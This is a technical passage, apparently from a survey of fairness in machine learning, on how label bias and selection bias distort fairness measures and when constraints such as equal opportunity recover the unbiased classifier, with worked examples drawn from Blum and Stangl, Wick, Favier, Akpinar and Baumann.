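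Fish and colleagues responded with a measure called *resilience to random bias*, one of the earliest uses of bias injection to judge fairness methods:

1. Give every person in a real dataset a new feature $b$, set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip. People with $b=0$ form the protected group.
2. Change each positive label in that group to negative with probability $\eta$. Fish and colleagues used 0.2.
3. Train a model on the altered labels.
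4. Count how often the model gives a positive decision to people in the protected group whose original label was positive.

In symbols, with $h$ for the model and $l$ for the original label, the measure is

$$\mathrm{RRB}_\eta = P\big(h(x,b)=l(x) \mid b=0,\ l(x)=1\big),$$

which is the protected group's true positive rate against the reference labels.

Using an invented group avoids the problem of choosing an unbiased dataset. A coin flip assigns the groups, so any errors about women in Adult fall on both groups about equally. A weakness is that nothing else in the record is related to $b$, whereas a person's sex is related to their job and working hours. Blinding would therefore be an unusually easy remedy, because without $b$ the training data would have only about one positive label in ten changed, and nothing to show which group the changes had harmed. The measure also gives a perfect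 score to a model that approves everyone, so it should be read alongside accuracy. Fish and colleagues present it as a minimum requirement, because an algorithm that can't recover from such mild bias is, they argue, unlikely to cope with worse.

The results were modest. On Adult, plain logistic regression scored 0.46, random relabelling 0.47, and Fish and colleagues' own method, which lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, 0.54. On German credit, using boosting, which combines many simple rules, random relabelling (0.863) and the lower cut-off (0.860) scored almost the same. The most striking result came from a marketing dataset of single people, where logistic regression scored 0.32 with random relabelling and 0.86 with the lower cut-off. The 0.86 needs checking because Fish and colleagues print the same value and standard deviation (0.8596 and 0.067) for the boosted model on German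 credit, so one of the two entries may be a copying error.

### What each bias does to each measure

Favier, Calders and colleagues worked out mathematically in *How to be fair?* (2023) how label bias and selection bias distort the data and the measurement of demographic parity. They write $P$ for probabilities in their imagined fair world and $P_D$ for those in the distorted data. They assume that a person's chance of being mislabelled or left out depends only on group and true label.

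For label bias, let $u_a$ be the chance that the files mark down a qualified member of group $a$, and $v_a$ the chance that they mark up an unqualified one. For a person with features $x$,

$$P_D(Y=1 \mid x,a) = (1-u_a)\,P(Y=1 \mid x,a) + v_a\,P(Y=0 \mid x,a).$$

In the example above, $u_a$ is 0.4 and $v_a$ is 0 for the disadvantaged group, so each member's chance of a positive label is 60% of what it should be. The distortion doesn't change their features or the number of people in each group. Demographic parity depends only on the decisions and the groups, so a given model has the same approval gap on the distorted data as on the original.

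Selection bias instead multiplies the odds of a positive label, meaning the chance of a positive label divided by the chance of a negative one. With $o(x,a)$ for the odds in the fair world and $o_D(x,a)$ for the odds in the distorted data,

$$o_D(x,a) = \delta_a\, o(x,a).$$

Here $\delta_a$ is the share of group $a$'s qualified people who stay in the data, divided by the share of its unqualified people who stay.

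Deleting half of the qualified people makes $\delta_a$ equal to 1/2. The overall odds in that group fall from 1:1 to 1:2, which corresponds to the example's base rate of 1/3. This time the people in the dataset do change. The deleted people tend to have the strong features that go with being qualified, so the remaining people have weaker features on average, and a correct model gives them lower scores on average.

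Favier and colleagues prove that more data won't fix this. Suppose both groups have the same base rate in the fair world, and deletion favours the unqualified in one group but not in the other. The correct model then shows an approval gap on the distorted data, however large the dataset, unless the features carry no information about the label.

Under the same assumptions, deletion leaves a random sample of the qualified and a random sample of the unqualified in each group, so the true and false positive rates used to measure equalized odds stay the same on average.

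| Measure | Label bias in the test set | Selection bias in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Unchanged | Distorted |
| Equalized odds | Distorted | Unchanged on average |
| Accuracy | Distorted | Can change, because the mix of people changes |

The second column depends on deletion being unrelated to a person's features among people with the same group and label. Legast and colleagues made some of their deletions depend on exam scores and found that selection bias also shifted equalized odds, though less than it shifted most other measures.

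These equations can also rule out some explanations of a dataset. Favier and colleagues give an example with 63 men and 37 women, where the files show these shares of positive labels:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

If any mislabelling was random, label bias can't account for the whole difference between men's and women's labels, and the two groups can't be equally likely to be qualified. Random errors should have left a mix of positive and negative labels among men with doctorates and among men with bachelor's degrees, but the labels within each group are all the same. The men's labels must therefore be right, which means 45 of 63 men (71%) are qualified. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of qualified women can have been mislabelled.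 At most 15 of the 37 women (41%) are therefore qualified.

The data do fit a different explanation, in which men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be qualified, but one in three qualified women is recorded as unqualified. The women's recorded rates are then exactly two thirds of the men's at every degree level. Favier and colleagues call the assumption of equal qualification at the same degree level "We're All Equal", a name that Wick and colleagues use for equal base rates. If this explanation is correct, leaving sex out of the model could be a reasonable remedy.

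The example treats shares in a tiny dataset as exact probabilities. Favier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has exact probabilities for real data, and that real bias may well depend on other features. Even when an explanation of the bias fits the data, many strengths of bias may fit equally well. Correcting for any one of them amounts to choosing a different cut-off for each group, and we cannot tell from the distorted data alone which cut-offs are right.

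### Simulations by Wick and colleagues

Wick and colleagues had already seen the practical effects in 2019. They generated people whose features and true labels were unrelated to group membership, then created a second set of labels with a controlled amount of bias. They did the same with COMPAS, using two-year reoffending as the true label. For each setting they compared six classifiers:

- an ordinary model trained on the biased labels;
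- the same kind of model trained on the unbiased labels, as an ideal that no practitioner could have;
- a random classifier;
- a model trained after reweighing;
- a model with a penalty for unequal approval rates in the training data;
- a model with the same penalty, measured on a separate set of people without labels.

The last of these was their own proposal. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log p_w(y_i \mid x_i) + \eta\,\big(\bar p_w(\text{protected}) - \bar p_w(\text{unprotected})\big)^2,$$

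where $\bar p_w$ is the average predicted probability of a positive label in a group of unlabelled people, and $\eta$ here sets the weight of the penalty. Nobody needs to know whether those people are qualified, because the penalty uses only their features and group.

Wick and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' approval rates, with 1 as the ideal. For accuracy they used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed positives and false positives. They averaged each result over ten generated datasets, or ten random splits of COMPAS.

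When Wick and colleagues added label bias, the fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary model against the biased test labels, as in most earlier research, but scored better against the unbiased ones. Their lead on the unbiased labels grew as the researchers added more bias. The same happened on the version of COMPAS with equal reoffending rates.

On the version with unequal rates, the fair classifiers at first did worse than the ordinary model, even when scored against the reference labels, because they were enforcing an equality that didn't exist. As label bias increased, they eventually overtook the ordinary model, presumably because the added errors now did more harm than the false assumption of equality.

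As label bias increased, the ordinary model's score against the biased labels first fell and then rose. Favier and colleagues explain that moderate bias makes the recorded labels hard to predict, whereas under extreme bias group membership alone predicts them well. An evaluator with only the recorded labels would think the model was improving as the discrimination got worse.

To simulate selection bias, Wick and colleagues made people with positive labels less likely to belong to the protected group, but only in the training data. The ordinary model was unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty on the training data both overcorrected and were unfair to the other group, more so as the selection bias grew. Only the model that used unlabelled people stayed close to a ratio of 1. As in the deletion example above, equal approval rates are the right target in an undistorted sample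 but not in distorted data.

Fair unlabelled data may be hard to find. One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a critical limitation, and said it was not obvious how to gather such data. For example, a lender whose branch staff turn women away could not draw the sample from its own files. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found its experimental validation lacking.

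The evidence on reweighing is harder to interpret. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant, as selection bias does, but in the opposite direction. If the fair world has equal base rates and the overall share of positive labels hasn't changed, reweighing should undo the selection bias exactly. In the deletion example, the overall share fell from 100 of 200 people to 75 of 175, so reweighing would make the groups' base rates equal again, but at about 43% instead of 50%.

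But reweighing overshot in Wick and colleagues' selection experiment. Their training data also contained 20% label bias throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how reweighing performs under selection bias alone. Favier and colleagues tested the two biases separately on artificial data, repeating each experiment ten times, and reweighing still did worse under selection bias than their theory predicted. They could not explain why, but suspected that the random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) responded weakly to weights.

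Another method in those experiments, adversarial debiasing, trains a model against a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's decisions. It had the best overall performance under label bias but did poorly under selection bias, where it disadvantaged one of the groups. A third method, which adjusts each feature separately to make the groups look alike, was less affected by increasing bias than the others. Favier and colleagues think their data may have favoured this method, because they had generated each feature independently of the others once label and group were fixed. More generally, a method may do well on synthetic data because it suits the way the data were generated.

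### Ten methods on students with two labels

The student dataset of Lenders and Calders let researchers look for the same reversal with human bias. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten fairness methods: four that change the training data, five that change the training procedure and one that changes the output. They trained small neural networks on other people's predictions about 856 students, using sex and parents' education as sensitive attributes. They tried each method at several strengths and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

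Fairer models were less accurate when scored against more of the same human predictions, which is the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the students' actual results. The ranking of methods also changed. Those with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the less biased ones, probably because a method can achieve a good trade-off on biased labels by reproducing as much of the bias as its fairness target allows.

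This is stronger evidence than a simulation in one respect, because no researcher wrote an equation for the bias. It still comes from only one small dataset. Lenders and Calders reported a similar pattern in preliminary experiments, but on data from the same students, so their result isn't independent confirmation.

Defrance and colleagues also ran the ten methods on five US census datasets, each covering about 621,000 to 3.2 million people. These datasets have only one label per person, so they went back to comparing fairness with accuracy on the available labels. Tighter fairness limits lowered performance, as usual. They also compared their benchmark with seven earlier ones and found that only the one by Cardoso and colleagues had used a second, less biased set of labels.

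### Does fairness cost accuracy?

A fairness constraint rules out some models, and the best of the remaining models cannot fit the training labels better than the best model overall. This is the argument for the claim, which Wick and colleagues quote from a 2017 paper by Berk and colleagues, that "demanding fairness of models always come at a cost of reduced accuracy". The argument does not apply to accuracy on the reference labels when they differ from the training labels. In the first worked example, replacing the copying classifier with the perfect one lowers accuracy on the recorded labels by ten percentage points and raises it on the reference labels by ten, and the same 20 people account for both changes.

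A fairness intervention improves accuracy only if it changes the decisions that were wrong. Wick and colleagues concede that their argument can look circular, because if the truth is assumed to be fair, fair models have an advantage. They reply that a classifier that decides at random is also fair, but it is not accurate. Likewise, the botched repair in the worked example achieves equal approval rates but is the least accurate of the three. Some experiments that score against reference labels still find that fairness interventions reduce accuracy.

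The loss of accuracy can also be real. Suppose a lender has recorded 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women as creditworthy. If those labels are correct, approving men and women at the same rate requires at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200. If 60 of the women were in fact creditworthy and loan officers marked 20 of them down, the lender could approve both groups at the same rate without any mistakes. In both cases, the highest accuracy possible with equal approval rates is 90% when measured against the recorded labels.

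## When a fairness constraint recovers the unbiased classifier

When the training labels are biased, a fairness constraint may rule out the classifiers that the bias would otherwise favour. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out when this happens in a model simple enough to check by hand. They assume unlimited data, so their results don't account for random error from small samples.

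The target is the Bayes optimal classifier, the rule with the lowest possible error on the undistorted population. A fairness constraint succeeds if the most accurate model that satisfies it on the biased data is this classifier.

### A population with two regions

The disadvantaged group makes up a share $r$ of the population. In each group, the optimal rule divides people by their features into an acceptance region and a rejection region. The dividing line may differ between the groups. (If one line suited both, a lender could learn it from the advantaged group's clean data and ignore the rest.) Blum and Stangl make three assumptions:

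- The optimal rule accepts the same share $p$ of each group.
- Each person's label contradicts the optimal rule with probability $\eta$, which is below one half and the same in both groups.
- These contradictions are random, so they have nothing to do with a person's features.

The resulting labels are the reference labels. A label that contradicts the optimal rule is still correct. For example, it may belong to someone who defaulted despite looking creditworthy on every feature the lender has. Together, the assumptions give both groups the same base rate, $p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta$.

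Bias then distorts the disadvantaged group's training data. Under selection bias, each person with a positive label stays in the data with probability $\beta$. Under label bias, each person with a positive label is recorded as negative with probability $\nu$. Both biases affect positives purely at random.

### How ordinary training goes wrong

Take 200 people from the disadvantaged group, 100 in each region, and let $\eta$ be 1/3. The table shows their labels before any bias, after deletion with $\beta=1/3$, and after relabelling with $\nu=1/2$.

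| | Acceptance region | Rejection region |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 67 positive, 33 negative | 33 positive, 67 negative |
| Two thirds of positives deleted | 22 positive, 33 negative | 11 positive, 67 negative |
| Half of positives relabelled | 33 positive, 67 negative | 17 positive, 83 negative |

After the deletion, negatives outnumber positives even among the people the optimal rule accepts. That rule makes 44 errors on these data, while rejecting the whole group makes only 33. Ordinary training minimizes errors, so it produces a classifier that rejects everyone in the group.

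This happens whenever $\beta$ falls below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which is 1/2 in the example. Label bias has the same effect at a lower rate. Relabelling just over a quarter of the positives is enough, because each relabelling removes a positive and adds a negative. If $\eta$ were zero, the acceptance region would contain no negatives, and deleting positives could not mislead a model with enough data unless all of them were deleted.

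### Why equal opportunity can help

Before the bias is added, the optimal rule accepts 67 of the group's 100 positives. It accepts 22 of the 33 that remain after the deletion, or 33 of the 50 that remain after the relabelling. The true positive rate is two thirds every time, because random deletion or relabelling removes the same fraction of positives from both regions. The advantaged group's rate is also two thirds, so the optimal rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data.

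Some other rule might satisfy it too and make fewer errors on those data. The obvious rival is to reject the whole disadvantaged group, but its true positive rate there is zero. A model that does this can satisfy equal opportunity only by rejecting the advantaged group's positives as well. Suppose the data also contain 800 people from the advantaged group, half in each region, so that $r$ is 0.2 before the deletion:

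| Rule | Errors, advantaged | Errors, disadvantaged | Total | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule for both groups | 267 | 44 | 311 | Satisfied |
| Optimal rule for the advantaged, reject all the disadvantaged | 267 | 33 | 300 | Violated |
| Reject everyone | 400 | 33 | 433 | Satisfied |

Without the constraint, training selects the second rule, which makes 300 errors. The constraint excludes that rule, and the optimal rule makes the fewest errors of those that remain.

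Blum and Stangl prove that this works under selection bias as long as

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta - \eta\big) > 0.$$

The first term measures how strongly the advantaged group's data favour the optimal rule over rejecting everyone. The second does the same for the disadvantaged group, and it turns negative once deletion leaves fewer positive than negative examples in the region the optimal rule accepts. The left side is about 0.24 in the example.

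With $r=0.2$, the condition simplifies to $\eta < (4+\beta)/(9+\beta)$. If $\eta$ is below 4/9, the constraint recovers the optimal rule as long as any positives remain. At $\eta=0.45$, more than 9% of the positives must remain. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most half the population, an $\eta$ below 1/3 is enough for every $\beta$.

For label bias, $1-2\nu$ takes the place of $\beta$, and the condition reduces to

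$$1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta).$$

With $r=0.2$ and $\eta=0.4$, the constraint recovers the unbiased classifier as long as fewer than five sixths of the positives are mislabeled. At the same settings, it also does so under any amount of deletion.

### The proof in outline

The proof has to deal with every possible rule, including those that get only some people wrong.

1. Suppose a rule satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data but departs from the optimal rule in both directions, refusing some people in the acceptance region and accepting some in the rejection region. Undo a little of each, keeping the true positive rate fixed. Positives are denser in the acceptance region, so undoing a share $\Delta$ of wrong acceptances requires undoing only $\Delta\eta/(1-\eta)$ of wrong refusals. Errors on the biased data fall in both groups. Continue until each group has only one kind of departure left.
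2. Equal true positive rates now force both groups to depart in the same direction and by the same share.
3. The number of errors changes in a straight line as that share grows, so the minimum lies at one end. The only candidates left are the optimal rule, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone.
4. The condition above guarantees that the optimal rule makes fewer errors than rejecting everyone. A second condition rules out accepting everyone, and it matters only if the bias also deletes negatives.

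The full theorem allows all the distortions together. Positives stay with probability $\beta_{+}$, negatives with probability $\beta_{-}$, and the remaining positives are relabelled with probability $\nu$. The two conditions become

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_{+}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{-}\big) > 0,$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big((1-\eta)\beta_{-} - \eta\beta_{+}(1-2\nu)\big) > 0.$$

Both hold for any amount of bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below 1/3.

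If the first condition fails, the constraint can reduce accuracy. Suppose $r$ is 0.4, $\eta$ is 0.45, $\beta$ is 0.3, and half of each group is in the acceptance region. The most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data then rejects everyone, which matches the reference labels for 50% of people. Ordinary training rejects only the disadvantaged group and matches the labels for 53%. The optimal rule matches them for 55% and satisfies the constraint, but training doesn't find it.

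### Other interventions on the same biases

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with equalized odds and reweighing. Their results, with "yes" meaning that the intervention recovers the optimal rule, are:

| Intervention | Selection bias | Label bias | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, if $(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r((1-\eta)\beta-\eta)>0$ | Yes, if $(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r((1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta)>0$ | Yes, if both conditions of the full theorem hold |
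| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Reweighing | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because positives relabelled as negatives are counted among the negatives. In the example with half of the positives relabelled, the disadvantaged group has 150 recorded negatives, 67 of them in the acceptance region. The optimal rule's false positive rate appears to be 44% in this group, against 33% in the advantaged group. Equalized odds requires the two rates to be equal, so it excludes the optimal rule.

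Blum and Stangl's version of reweighing raises the weight of the disadvantaged group's positives until their share matches the advantaged group's. After the relabelling, the disadvantaged group has 50 recorded positives and 150 negatives, so each positive needs a weight of 3. In the acceptance region, positives then have a total weight of 100 and negatives 67. In the rejection region, positives have 50 and negatives 83. A model trained with these weights makes the right decision in both regions, even though the wrong labels are still in the data.

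Reweighing changes nothing when the biases leave the overall share of positive labels the same. For example, a group might have 120 people, 30 of them positive, with no noise. The bias deletes 60 of the 90 negatives and relabels 15 of the positives as negative. Of the 60 people left, 15 have a positive label, which is still a quarter, so the weights don't change. But the acceptance region now contains 15 recorded positives and 15 recorded negatives, and slightly more bias would lead the model to reject everyone. Equal opportunity still recovers the optimal rule in this case.

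### A correction on demographic parity

The table omits demographic parity because Blum and Stangl judged it inadequate for every type of bias they studied. They are right about selection bias, because deleting positives from one group lowers the share of that group that the optimal rule approves, and the rule then violates demographic parity.

They write only that demographic parity has "similar limitations" under label bias, which is a mistake. Relabelling doesn't change anyone's features or remove anyone from the data, so the optimal rule still approves a share $p$ of each group. The rest of the proof works with approval rates in place of true positive rates and gives the same condition as for equal opportunity, $1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta)$. This is consistent with simulations in which demographic parity repairs label bias.

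Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a theorem on demographic parity that reduces to the same condition when nobody has been deleted from the data. The theorem is meant to cover deletion too, but its proof treats approval rates as unchanged by the bias. Deletion changes them, so that part of the theorem is unreliable.

### Loosening the assumptions

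Sharma and Deshpande also found a shorter way to see why recovery is possible. Let $q$ be a disadvantaged person's chance of a positive label given their features, and let $c=\beta_{-}/\beta_{+}$. In the biased data that chance becomes

$$\tilde q = \frac{(1-\nu)\,q}{(1-c)\,q + c}.$$

In the deletion example, the chances in the two regions fall from 67% and 33% to 40% and 14%, so their order stays the same. An ordinary model approves people whose chance is at least 50%, so it rejects both regions. Any cut-off between 14% and 40% would reproduce the optimal rule, and the constraint works by moving the group's cut-off into that range.

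Real populations have no such gap. People's chances of repaying are spread over the whole range, so a slightly wrong cut-off changes some decisions. Sharma and Deshpande deal with this by letting a classifier abstain, at a fixed penalty, on people whose chances are close to even. If the best classifier of this kind satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, the constrained model trained on biased data agrees with it on all of them, provided the two conditions of the full theorem hold with the penalty in place of $\eta$. The result offers no guarantee about borderline applicants, whom a lender still has to approve or refuse.

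Another result applies to any class of models, provided that small changes in people's chances, up to a size $\epsilon$, do not alter which model is best. It restricts deletion much more, because positives and negatives have to survive at nearly equal rates. With $\epsilon=0.05$, $r=0.2$ and nobody missing, it holds when up to a quarter of the positives have wrong labels. The worked example, with two thirds of the positives deleted and all the negatives kept, is far from meeting the result's conditions.

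Bias may also build up over time, for instance when a lender repeatedly trains on records that earlier officers distorted. Sharma and Deshpande show that repeated rounds of bias act like one larger bias. With $r=0.2$ and $\eta=0.4$, the limit for label bias is five sixths (about 83%). If each round relabelled half of the remaining positives, recovery would still be possible after two rounds (75% relabelled) but not after three (87.5%).

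All these results require the bias to be random among people with the same group and label. In *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) studied an adversary who can arbitrarily corrupt a share $\alpha$ of the training data. Up to constant factors, the loss of accuracy is $\alpha$ under demographic parity and $\sqrt{\alpha}$ under equal opportunity. If 1% of the data is corrupt, the losses are on the order of 1% and 10% respectively. Equal opportunity, the constraint that works best under random deletion, is therefore the more vulnerable of the two to deliberate tampering. A likely reason is that it depends only on the positives in each group, and there may be so few of them that a handful of planted records can shift the true positive rate.

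A lender with some unbiased data does not need to assume equal base rates. Diana and Tolbert (2023), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, consider data that are missing positives at a different unknown rate for each of several overlapping groups. They show that a small unbiased sample is enough to estimate these rates and reweight the biased data, even when there are too many combinations of groups to estimate a rate for each one separately. Such a sample is hard to find, as was the unlabelled data that Wick and colleagues needed.

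### When the group mix explains the gain

Training data can also contain too few people from one group without any distortion within that group. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of fairness constraints in this case, including one that requires equal error rates. Suppose an ordinary model is wrong about 10% of the majority group and 30% of the minority group, and a constrained model is wrong about 20% of each. By their theorem, the constrained model is more accurate overall only if the majority group makes up less than half of the population the lender will use it on.

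They also prove that a constraint can reduce accuracy even when the optimal rule satisfies it, as in the example above where training rejected everyone. For equalized odds, they show that training is certain to recover the optimal rule if that rule satisfies the constraint and the overall share of positive labels is the same in the training data as in the target population. This holds however distorted the mix of groups within each label is. Deleting only the disadvantaged group's positives lowers the overall share of positives, so Blum and Stangl need a further condition to guarantee recovery in that case.

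Maity and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, with four groups defined by sex and race. They trained on the original data and tested on a population resampled to make the groups equal in size while keeping the overall share of reoffenders the same. On the resampled population, a model with a tight equalized-odds limit was 65.2% accurate, compared with 63.4% for one with a loose limit. On ordinary test data, the model with the tight limit was 66.0% accurate and the one with the loose limit 66.8%. Standard deviations across the 100 random splits were between 0.9 and 1.3 percentage points, so the 1.8-point gain on the resampled population is larger than the typical variation between splits, and the 0.8-point loss on ordinary test data is slightly smaller.

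Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that such gains are often measured unfairly, against an ordinary model that has learned from the wrong mix of groups. A fairness constraint can happen to give the smaller group more influence and so partly correct the mix, but a researcher could do that directly by giving the group's records more weight. Asiaee and Aryan recommend making this correction to the ordinary model before comparing it with fairness interventions.

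The best correction is usually incomplete. If a group is a share $\pi_{\text{train}}$ of the training data and $\pi_{\text{target}}$ of the target population, Asiaee and Aryan give it a total weight of

$$\lambda = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{target}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}},$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a group that makes up 10% of a hospital's training data and 30% of its future patients, a $\gamma$ of 1/4 gives a weight of 25%. Going all the way to 30% would make the model depend too heavily on the chance features of a few records. The right $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

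This objection doesn't undermine Blum and Stangl's theorem. Their unconstrained model can fit a separate rule to each group, so with unlimited data the relative size of the groups doesn't affect it. Their constraint corrects a distortion within the disadvantaged group, and giving the whole group more weight could not correct that.

### How much data the theorem needs

Akpinar and colleagues used their sandbox tool to test how well the theorem holds with limited data. They tested equalized odds under selection bias, one of the combinations that should work. Each simulated person had three features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The optimal rule weighted them by −0.7, 0.5 and 1.5 in the advantaged group and by 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 in the disadvantaged group. The researchers set $r$ to 0.2 and $\eta$ to 0.4, deleted varying shares of the disadvantaged group's positives from the training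 data, and repeated the experiment 50 times. The model was a seven-parameter logistic regression with three weights for each group and one shared constant.

These settings satisfy Blum and Stangl's condition, since its left side, $0.08+0.12\beta$, is positive. Akpinar and colleagues print the condition without its final $-\eta$, and in that form it would hold for any $\eta$ below one half. With so much noise, even the optimal rule matches only 60% of the labels, so Akpinar and colleagues measured how often the trained model agreed with the optimal rule. Their printed formula gives the share of people on whom the two disagree, so agreement is one minus that share.

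| Training cases | Average agreement with the optimal rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 0.837 |
| 3,000 | 0.942 |
| 30,000 | 0.982 |

The result with 300 cases was poor because the model had very few positive examples from the disadvantaged group. About 60 of the 300 cases come from that group, and about 30 of those have a positive label, so deleting 90% of these positives leaves about three. At that level of bias, the constrained model agreed with the optimal rule on only about 64% of the disadvantaged group.

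With 3,000 cases, the ordinary model did better than the constrained one when 20% or fewer of the positives were missing. The theory also explains this result, because at $\eta=0.4$ ordinary training goes wrong only when more than a third of the positives are missing. Below that level, the constraint has no error to correct and only adds noise. With 30,000 cases, the constrained model did better at almost every level of bias. Setting a separate threshold for each group after training gave very similar results to constraining the training itself.

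Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the theorem may not help in many practical settings, where data are scarce or the bias is moderate. The model has only seven parameters, and a more complex one would probably need even more data. But 40% noise is severe, and a less noisy problem would presumably need less data.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

They then broke the assumptions one at a time, again with 30,000 training cases.

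In the test with unequal base rates, 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives were missing. When the optimal rule accepted 50% of the disadvantaged group and 80% of the advantaged group, the constrained model agreed with it on only 42.3% of the disadvantaged group, less than the 50% expected from random guessing. The constraint would exclude the optimal rule here even if the data were unbiased, because the rule's true positive rate differs between the groups. With 40% noise, that rate is 60% for the disadvantaged group and 86% for the advantaged group.

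Akpinar and colleagues kept the noise at 40% in the advantaged group and varied it from 0 to 45% in the disadvantaged group. Agreement in the disadvantaged group fell as the two noise levels moved apart. If the optimal rule accepts half of each group and the noise is 40% in one and 20% in the other, its true positive rates are 60% and 80%, so equal opportunity would exclude it too. Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to noise that varies between people and between groups, as long as base rates are equal. Both base rates in this example are 50%, but the optimal rule still violates equal opportunity, so their extension must also assume that the optimal rule satisfies equal opportunity before any bias is added.

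Undersampling the disadvantaged group, by deleting people regardless of their label, left agreement in the group above 0.9 for smaller deletions. Agreement fell to 0.694 when 99% of the group was deleted, because only about 60 of its original 6,000 members remained in the training data.

**A missing feature.** The simulation replaced the first feature with zero for some of the disadvantaged group. Agreement stayed above 0.95 for most amounts of missing data but dropped to 0.635 when the feature was missing for the whole group. The missing data caused this drop, not the constraint, because a model can't learn the weight of a feature that is always zero, and this feature has the largest weight in the group's optimal rule. For normally distributed features, the rules with and without that weight agree on a share $1-\theta/\pi$ of people, where $\theta$ is the angle between their weight vectors.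 Dropping the first weight from (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) gives an angle of about 66 degrees and an agreement of 0.634, almost exactly the simulated 0.635.

The four failures therefore have different remedies. More data would fix the undersampling, and collecting the missing feature would fix the last failure. No amount of data would help with unequal base rates or unequal noise, because the constraint is wrong for those populations.

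In a separate demonstration, Akpinar and colleagues deleted records from one group and then applied a method that removes correlations between the sensitive attribute and the other features. The model seemed to improve as the bias increased when they scored it on the biased data, but it did not improve significantly on the undistorted data.

### The same biases in real datasets

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, injected Blum and Stangl's two biases into synthetic data and real datasets, including Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS. They distorted only the training data. Many standard fair classifiers became much less accurate and much less fair as the bias grew. A plain logistic regression trained on the undistorted data was often both fairer and more accurate than most of the fair classifiers trained on biased data.

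A few simple methods stayed stable, including reweighing and exponentiated gradient, which enforces a constraint by solving a series of reweighted training problems. The result for reweighing agrees with the theory for each bias on its own, but the theory can't fully explain it, since groups in datasets such as Adult have different base rates in the original labels. For the same reason, stability here means staying close to labels that may already have been biased before Sharma and colleagues added more bias.

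## Biased features and biased labels in simulated admissions and lending

Blum and Stangl's theorem covers wrong labels and missing people. A lender's or college's data may instead have distorted features, or may accurately record a gap that an injustice created. In 2023, Baumann and colleagues used their generator to test the same few interventions on four such cases.

### The four cases

The bias is either historical or a matter of measurement, and it affects either a feature or the label. With women as the disadvantaged group, the four cases are:

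| | Historical bias | Measurement bias |
|---|---|---|
| Feature: test scores in college admissions | Women are less prepared, perhaps because of worse schooling, and their scores reflect it | Women are as well prepared as men, but the test gives them lower scores |
| Label: loan repayment | Women really do repay less often than men with the same features | Women are as creditworthy as men, but clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines |

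In each case Baumann and colleagues raised the bias from 0 to 9, and their experiment script, *plots.py*, uses 13 strengths in that range. The researchers trained a random forest on the data and compared four versions:

- an ordinary model that uses every feature, including sex;
- a blinded model, trained without sex;
- the ordinary model with a separate cut-off for each group, set to equalize approval rates (demographic parity);
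- the ordinary model with separate cut-offs that equalize true positive rates (equal opportunity).

They measured accuracy and the gaps between the groups in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates. They also compared how many approved applicants and how many refused applicants deserved approval. In the experiment with label bias, they gave the interventions only the recorded labels but scored the results against the true ones.

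Baumann and colleagues present the results as curves, so the percentages below for a bias of strength 4 are rough estimates calculated from the generator's equations and the parameter values in Baumann's thesis. The calculation assumes a model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. A random forest would probably be somewhat less accurate. A bias of strength 4 lowers each woman's score by 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a large penalty.

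### When the gap in preparation is real

Adding historical bias to test scores made the ordinary model violate every fairness criterion, and the gaps between men and women grew as the bias increased. At bias strength 4, 62% of men and 30% of women were qualified, and the model admitted 62% of men and 27% of women.

Blinding had no effect. A man and a woman with the same test score are equally likely to be qualified, so adding the applicant's sex to a model that already uses the score does not improve its predictions. The gap enters the model through the scores, which blinding does not remove.

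Demographic parity closed the gap in admissions but reduced accuracy, and the reduction was larger when there was more bias. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups' base rates really differ. In the calculation, the model admits 43% of each group, and its accuracy falls from 87% to 81%.

Demographic parity also widens other gaps between men and women. The ordinary model admits 88% of qualified men and 79% of qualified women, compared with 66% of qualified men and 95% of qualified women under demographic parity. Among admitted applicants, 88% of men and 85% of women are qualified under the ordinary model, compared with 97% of men and 66% of women under demographic parity. Baumann and colleagues also found that demographic parity widened these gaps, as expected from the known conflicts between fairness criteria.

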